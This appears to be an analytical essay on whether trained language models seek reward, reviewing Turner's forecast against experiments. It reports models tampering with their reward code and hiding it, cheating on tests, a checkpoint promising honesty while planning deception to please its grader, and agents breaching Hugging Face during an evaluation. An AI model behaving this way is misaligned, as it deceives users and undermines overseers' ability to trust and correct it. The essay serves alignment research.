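- Turner's note includes them, since developers train them with policy gradients. His forecast that ordinary training won't make reward a policy's primary goal therefore covers them, though pretraining has made him less sure of it.

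When Herd called language models model-free, another participant strongly disagreed and said they are model-based even before reinforcement learning. Both can be right, because "model-free" describes the training algorithm, while the network it trains may contain predictions of all kinds. OthelloGPT, a network trained only to predict the next move in Othello, contains a representation of the board, yet people still call it model-free. Herd thought the term was too unclear here to be useful and preferred to ask which properties of a model produce which behaviour.

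Language models often work under the same conditions as the recurrent network in the bandit task. A model writing code can run the tests, see that they failed, and try something else while its weights stay frozen, much as the network changes arms. What counts as success also differs from one task to the next. But the user normally wants the tests to pass too, so a model that cares about the user's program would respond to the failure in the same way as one that seeks reward.

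A model that plans may or may not be aiming at reward. Suppose a model drafts three repairs to a program and reasons about which to submit. If it picks the one most likely to satisfy the grader, it is searching for reward using its best guess about what earns it, as Gwern describes. It could instead search just as hard for the repair most likely to fix the user's problem. Turner's exception for planners covers only the first case, and we can't distinguish the two just by knowing that the model was trained with PPO.

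## What experiments and deployed models show

Knowing that developers trained a model with PPO doesn't tell us whether it submits the repair that satisfies the grader or the one that fixes the user's program. We can only find out by studying what trained models do. Users and researchers have reported many language models that cheat on tests, usually calling this *reward hacking*. A report can count against one of the four readings without affecting the others, and the shared name makes it hard to tell which reading it counts against.

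### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Turner's December 2025 restatement traces the confusion to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, whose definition of reward hacking covered two different behaviours. One is *reward optimization*, in which an AI tries to raise the reward number for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function to always output the largest possible value, or search for the input its reward model scores highest. The other is *specification gaming*, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of writing the function that should calculate them.

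Turner thinks nearly everything people had observed by then was specification gaming. He says Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut more corners than any other deployed model he had used, but he doesn't count this as evidence that it wanted reward.

Turner himself began drafting a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions had failed, but then remembered that he had never meant it to cover specification gaming. To support this memory, he points to an old exchange with John Wentworth, another safety researcher. Wentworth had objected that Turner's plan for training an AI that cares about diamonds didn't explain why the AI wouldn't game its specification. Turner cites his essay constantly, but he didn't cite it in his reply to Wentworth. This is decent evidence of what he meant in 2022, though it has no bearing on what AIs want.

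If we accept his split, a hardcoded test answer is not evidence for or against the definition reading or the terminal-goal reading. How it bears on the not-learned reading depends on why the model hardcoded the answer. The model may have expected the tests to determine its reward, or training may have made hardcoding a habit.

In the comments on the restatement, one reader doubted that there is a natural distinction between specification gaming and going after the reward signal. The reader recalled an AI that had to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero, which looks like tampering with the score. Another commenter replied with a causal chain that runs from the AI's action to the things it affects, then to the reward function, the reward and the update. On this view, overwriting the timer is specification gaming because the timer, like a camera, supplies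 an input to the reward function. The trash robot would be gaming the specification if it covered a camera that checks the floor, but going after the signal if it rewired the button. The commenter agreed that there are probably edge cases. Coding produces many of them, because when the reward is simply whether the tests pass, the test file is arguably part of the reward function.

Another objection accepts the split but gives it less weight. One commenter thought that models like OpenAI's o3 do "want" to solve the task, in a weak sense, and will do strange things that training never rewarded if these fit their idea of solving it. That idea can include tampering with test code, so it is closer to reward than to what the human intended. The commenter didn't expect o3 to short-circuit its own reward if it could, but thought that if the trend from GPT-3 to o3 continued, training could become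 unsafe for much the same reasons that make pure reward optimizers unsafe. Turner's forecast could still be right even if this argument about danger is correct.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post of March 2026, divides the cases differently. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* takes place in training, when a model earns high reward through a strategy that its developers would rather not have rewarded. *Task gaming* is cheating on a task that someone set in the prompt, whatever caused the model to cheat. The two often go together, but not always:

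- A chatbot that learns to flatter its raters exploits a faulty reward, though it isn't cheating on any task.
- A model may cheat on a user's tests even if training never rewarded cheating, perhaps because well-designed training made it persistent and the persistence carried over.

This split depends on whether a faulty training reward produced the behaviour, while Turner's depends on what the AI is after, so neither type of case here shows that a model wants reward. The author makes an exception for a model that works out how training assigns its reward and cares about getting it. For that model, earning reward is the task, so the two types are nearly the same. The author knew of no such model in March 2026.

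An AI can know that its raters like flattery and its developers don't, and still flatter out of habit. This knowledge makes reward-seeking possible but doesn't show that reward-seeking caused the flattery. That somewhat weakens one commenter's argument for taking reward-seekers more seriously than Turner does, which is that a fully situationally aware AI that hacks its reward is always gaming a task.

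"Reward hacking" is still used as a single broad term. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines it as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly, which covers every case described so far.

### When a model writes about reward

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and some of them mention reward. Turner gives four explanations for a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X", and they have different consequences for the readings:

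| Explanation | What the sentence would mean | Reading it would count against, if common |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppy language | "Reward" is shorthand for doing well | None |
| Pattern-matching | The model repeats how its pretraining text describes AIs | None, unless the model also acts on the idea |
| Instrumental reasoning | Reward will help the model reach some other goal | Not-learned |
| Terminal valuation | The model wants the reward itself | Not-learned and terminal-goal |

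The written reasoning alone can't settle which explanation is right, so it helps to compare it with the model's actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, makes this comparison for two *checkpoints* (copies saved partway through training) from the o3 line of models. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. The researchers say they picked this transcript because it was striking, so it shows that the behaviour happens but not how often.

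Anthropic has also studied thoughts that models don't write down. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of graders, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

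The Fable result is hard to explain as sloppy language, because wording alone shouldn't affect how much reward the model earns. It also supports a premise of Christiano's argument, that thinking about the grader can increase reward. However, interfering with a network may also damage other things, which could explain some of the lost reward.

### Two experiments on how cheating spreads

Turner's main experimental support is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic paper. The researchers trained language models on a series of flawed tasks. In the early tasks, a model could score well by flattering the user, and in later ones it could alter a checklist that recorded its work. The researchers then put the models in a new situation where the models could edit the code that calculated their reward.

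Turner reports that this happened in 8 of 33,000 trials (about 0.02%). In its announcement of the paper, Anthropic reported 45 of 32,768 (about 0.14%), including 7 in which the model also hid what it had done.

Turner says the essay predicted exactly this result. The result supports his split, because models that had learned to game one specification after another almost never went on to change the reward itself. It supports the terminal-goal reading more weakly. A model that wanted reward above all and understood the code should have edited it nearly every time, but these models may also have edited it so rarely because they didn't notice the opportunity or expected to be caught. They were also 2024 models, which probably understood much less about their own training than current ones do.

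*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025) describes an experiment in which cheating increased even though the researchers never rewarded it. They gave a model coding problems that included an incorrect test, so that the model could cheat by hardcoding an answer to pass it. The experiment had three steps:

- The researchers collected answers while a prompt encouraged the model to cheat.
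- They threw out every answer that cheated.
- They trained the model on the remaining honest answers, with the encouragement removed from the prompt.

After training, the model cheated more, even on problems of the same kind. The researchers' explanation is that the honest answers came with reasoning that dwelt on cheating, and training strengthened both.

So a model that cheats hasn't necessarily learned that cheating is rewarded. The experiment also fits Turner's view that training strengthens whatever thinking accompanied a good result. But that mechanism is a problem for his forecast, because if a model thinks about its reward while giving a good answer, training can strengthen that habit too, as it did for the diner who thought about how rewarding the pizza would be. The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately created the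 mismatch between prompt and reasoning.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In December 2025, Turner wrote that nobody had experimental data on models that choose actions to maximize reward without tampering with the reward mechanism. The Apollo Research and OpenAI study, published in July 2026, supplies some. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards changes what it does.

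When a prompt states the grader's preference, models tend to recognize it as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers, written as if some claim were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each imaginary world. The documents describe what various people or systems prefer but never how AI models behave, so a model can't simply imitate an AI in the text.

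The measurement works like this:

- Take two copies of the same model.
- Train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) and users prefer loops (a longer way). Train the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
- Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.
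- Subtract the second copy's rate from the first's.

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users and near zero for one that ignored both.

The researchers needed opposed preferences because an earlier version with only one preference failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then given it documents saying that EU law favored comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might copy the grader's style because it assumes users share the grader's taste.

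To check the method, the researchers used their three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. The model trained to please the grader, for example, favored the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that model, and note that ordinary gpt-oss-120b already leans toward the grader. They may be right, but this means that a small gap for a single model proves little, so it is safer to compare versions of one model.

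The researchers ran this test on four o3 checkpoints from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training, so none of them is the o3 that the public used. The documents covered the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that training hadn't just made the model more responsive to authorities in general. The increase in the grader's favour was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

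Style choices are harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. A supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model can't complete its coding task without breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others had learned the reverse. The figures show how often each copy broke its promise:

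| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplies them by about 68 for the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's view that lying is a failure even if the task gets done, but reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model stayed honest. It then made the promise while planning to break it. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

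The researchers also tested models that an outside group had trained to cheat. The average gap in favour of the grader's preferred list style was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The effect of such training on reward-seeking can therefore vary widely between models, which is another reason not to infer a model's motive from its cheating alone.

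The o3 results are the strongest evidence here against the not-learned reading. They come from a real training run at a leading company, and the behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about the grader, so a fixed habit can't explain it. However, most of the tests involve programming. The gap also widened in the test about falsifying a report, but the researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Safety training might also have reduced reward-seeking.

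The 87% result doesn't weaken the terminal-goal reading. The researchers' definition deliberately covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval so that nobody will modify it, and either could produce that figure. Nobody has yet run the button experiment on o3, which would involve convincing it that a high score will have no further effect and checking whether it still pursues one.

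Evidence from outside controlled tests is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded, as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the automatic scorer worked. That shows a strong interest in the scorer, but agents that simply wanted to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly would have had the same interest.

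### Turner's two forecasts

Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't "spontaneously" produce a reward optimizer. By his criteria, he would be wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major AI company or a credible replication showed a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time when it has a clear choice, learned to do so in standard training, and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Influence includes tampering with the reward function, changing stored values and deceiving the process that assigns reward.

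His other forecast, about the cause, fails only if the forecast above fails and someone also rules out imitation. Researchers could do this by getting the same result from a model whose training data contained no text about AI, by reliably removing the stereotype of the badly behaved AI and finding that the behaviour persists, or by tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone. Requiring them to rule out imitation is sensible because Turner now thinks models may learn to chase reward from reading that AIs chase it.

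The o3 checkpoints don't meet the conditions. In the 87% case, the same behavior serves both the grader's reward and the coding task, so the model gives up honesty rather than the task, even though the rate looks high enough. The request for an odd number is closer to the choice Turner has in mind, but the model only gave an answer the grader would reward and did not interfere with the scoring. Even on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the rate of actions aimed at the grader stayed around 40%.

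Turner's condition about standard training is fair, because he agrees that developers could build a reward optimizer on purpose. The 70% threshold is harder to judge, since a model's behaviour may vary by context. Suppose a model takes the reward 95% of the time in programming and 15% of the time everywhere else, and a study tests both equally. The average is 55%, which is below the threshold, so Turner's forecast holds even though the model is clearly a reward optimizer when it programs. Turner can defend this result, because his claim is about a system's primary goal.

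Turner's condition about influencing the signal is stricter than his own definition of a reward optimizer. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines one by its choices alone, and in 2025 he wrote that reward optimization includes behaviour without tampering. A model that gave wrong answers in every subject whenever the grader preferred them would be a reward optimizer by his definition, but it wouldn't count against the forecast unless its answers amounted to deceiving the grader. Turner needs some such condition, because otherwise a model that hardcodes test answers out of habit might count. A contrastive test would exclude habits more precisely, since habits don't change with beliefs about the grader.

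The conditions can also give the wrong answer about the terminal-goal reading, in either direction. A reward-seeker that recognizes the "clear choice" as a test may pick the task because it thinks evaluators reward loyalty. When the researchers gave gpt-5.5 a choice between the grader's style and the user's, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user's way. Such a model would not refute Turner's forecast, even if reward was its main goal. But a schemer that takes over its reward function to protect some other goal could meet all three conditions without valuing reward for its own sake.

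### A reviewer's two reversals

Olli Järviniemi's changing verdict on the essay shows how easily even a careful reader can conflate these questions. In his review, he ranked it among the best posts of its year, but he was already sympathetic to the complaint that it went a bit too far. He thought there were reasonable arguments for giving reward maximization special attention, and he was bothered that "maximizing reward" can mean several different things.

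When someone asked why he had withdrawn the review, he said he had been conforming to Turner's critics and had felt insecure about not knowing the details of the algorithms people use. He didn't cite any experiment. He now thought the withdrawal had probably been a mistake, and he reinstated the review with a clarification.

The review endorsed the definition reading, which he still accepted, but the clarification rejects the not-learned reading. He is undecided on the terminal-goal reading. He doesn't know how strategic the behaviour will become, but thinks there is a real possibility that "optimizing a lot for getting high reward" will describe future models well.

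Järviniemi and Turner both cite Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating, Järviniemi as an example of reward-seeking and Turner as an example of specification gaming. The cheating fits both descriptions. To choose between them, someone would have to change what Sonnet 3.7 believes about its grader, as researchers did with o3, and see whether the cheating changes.
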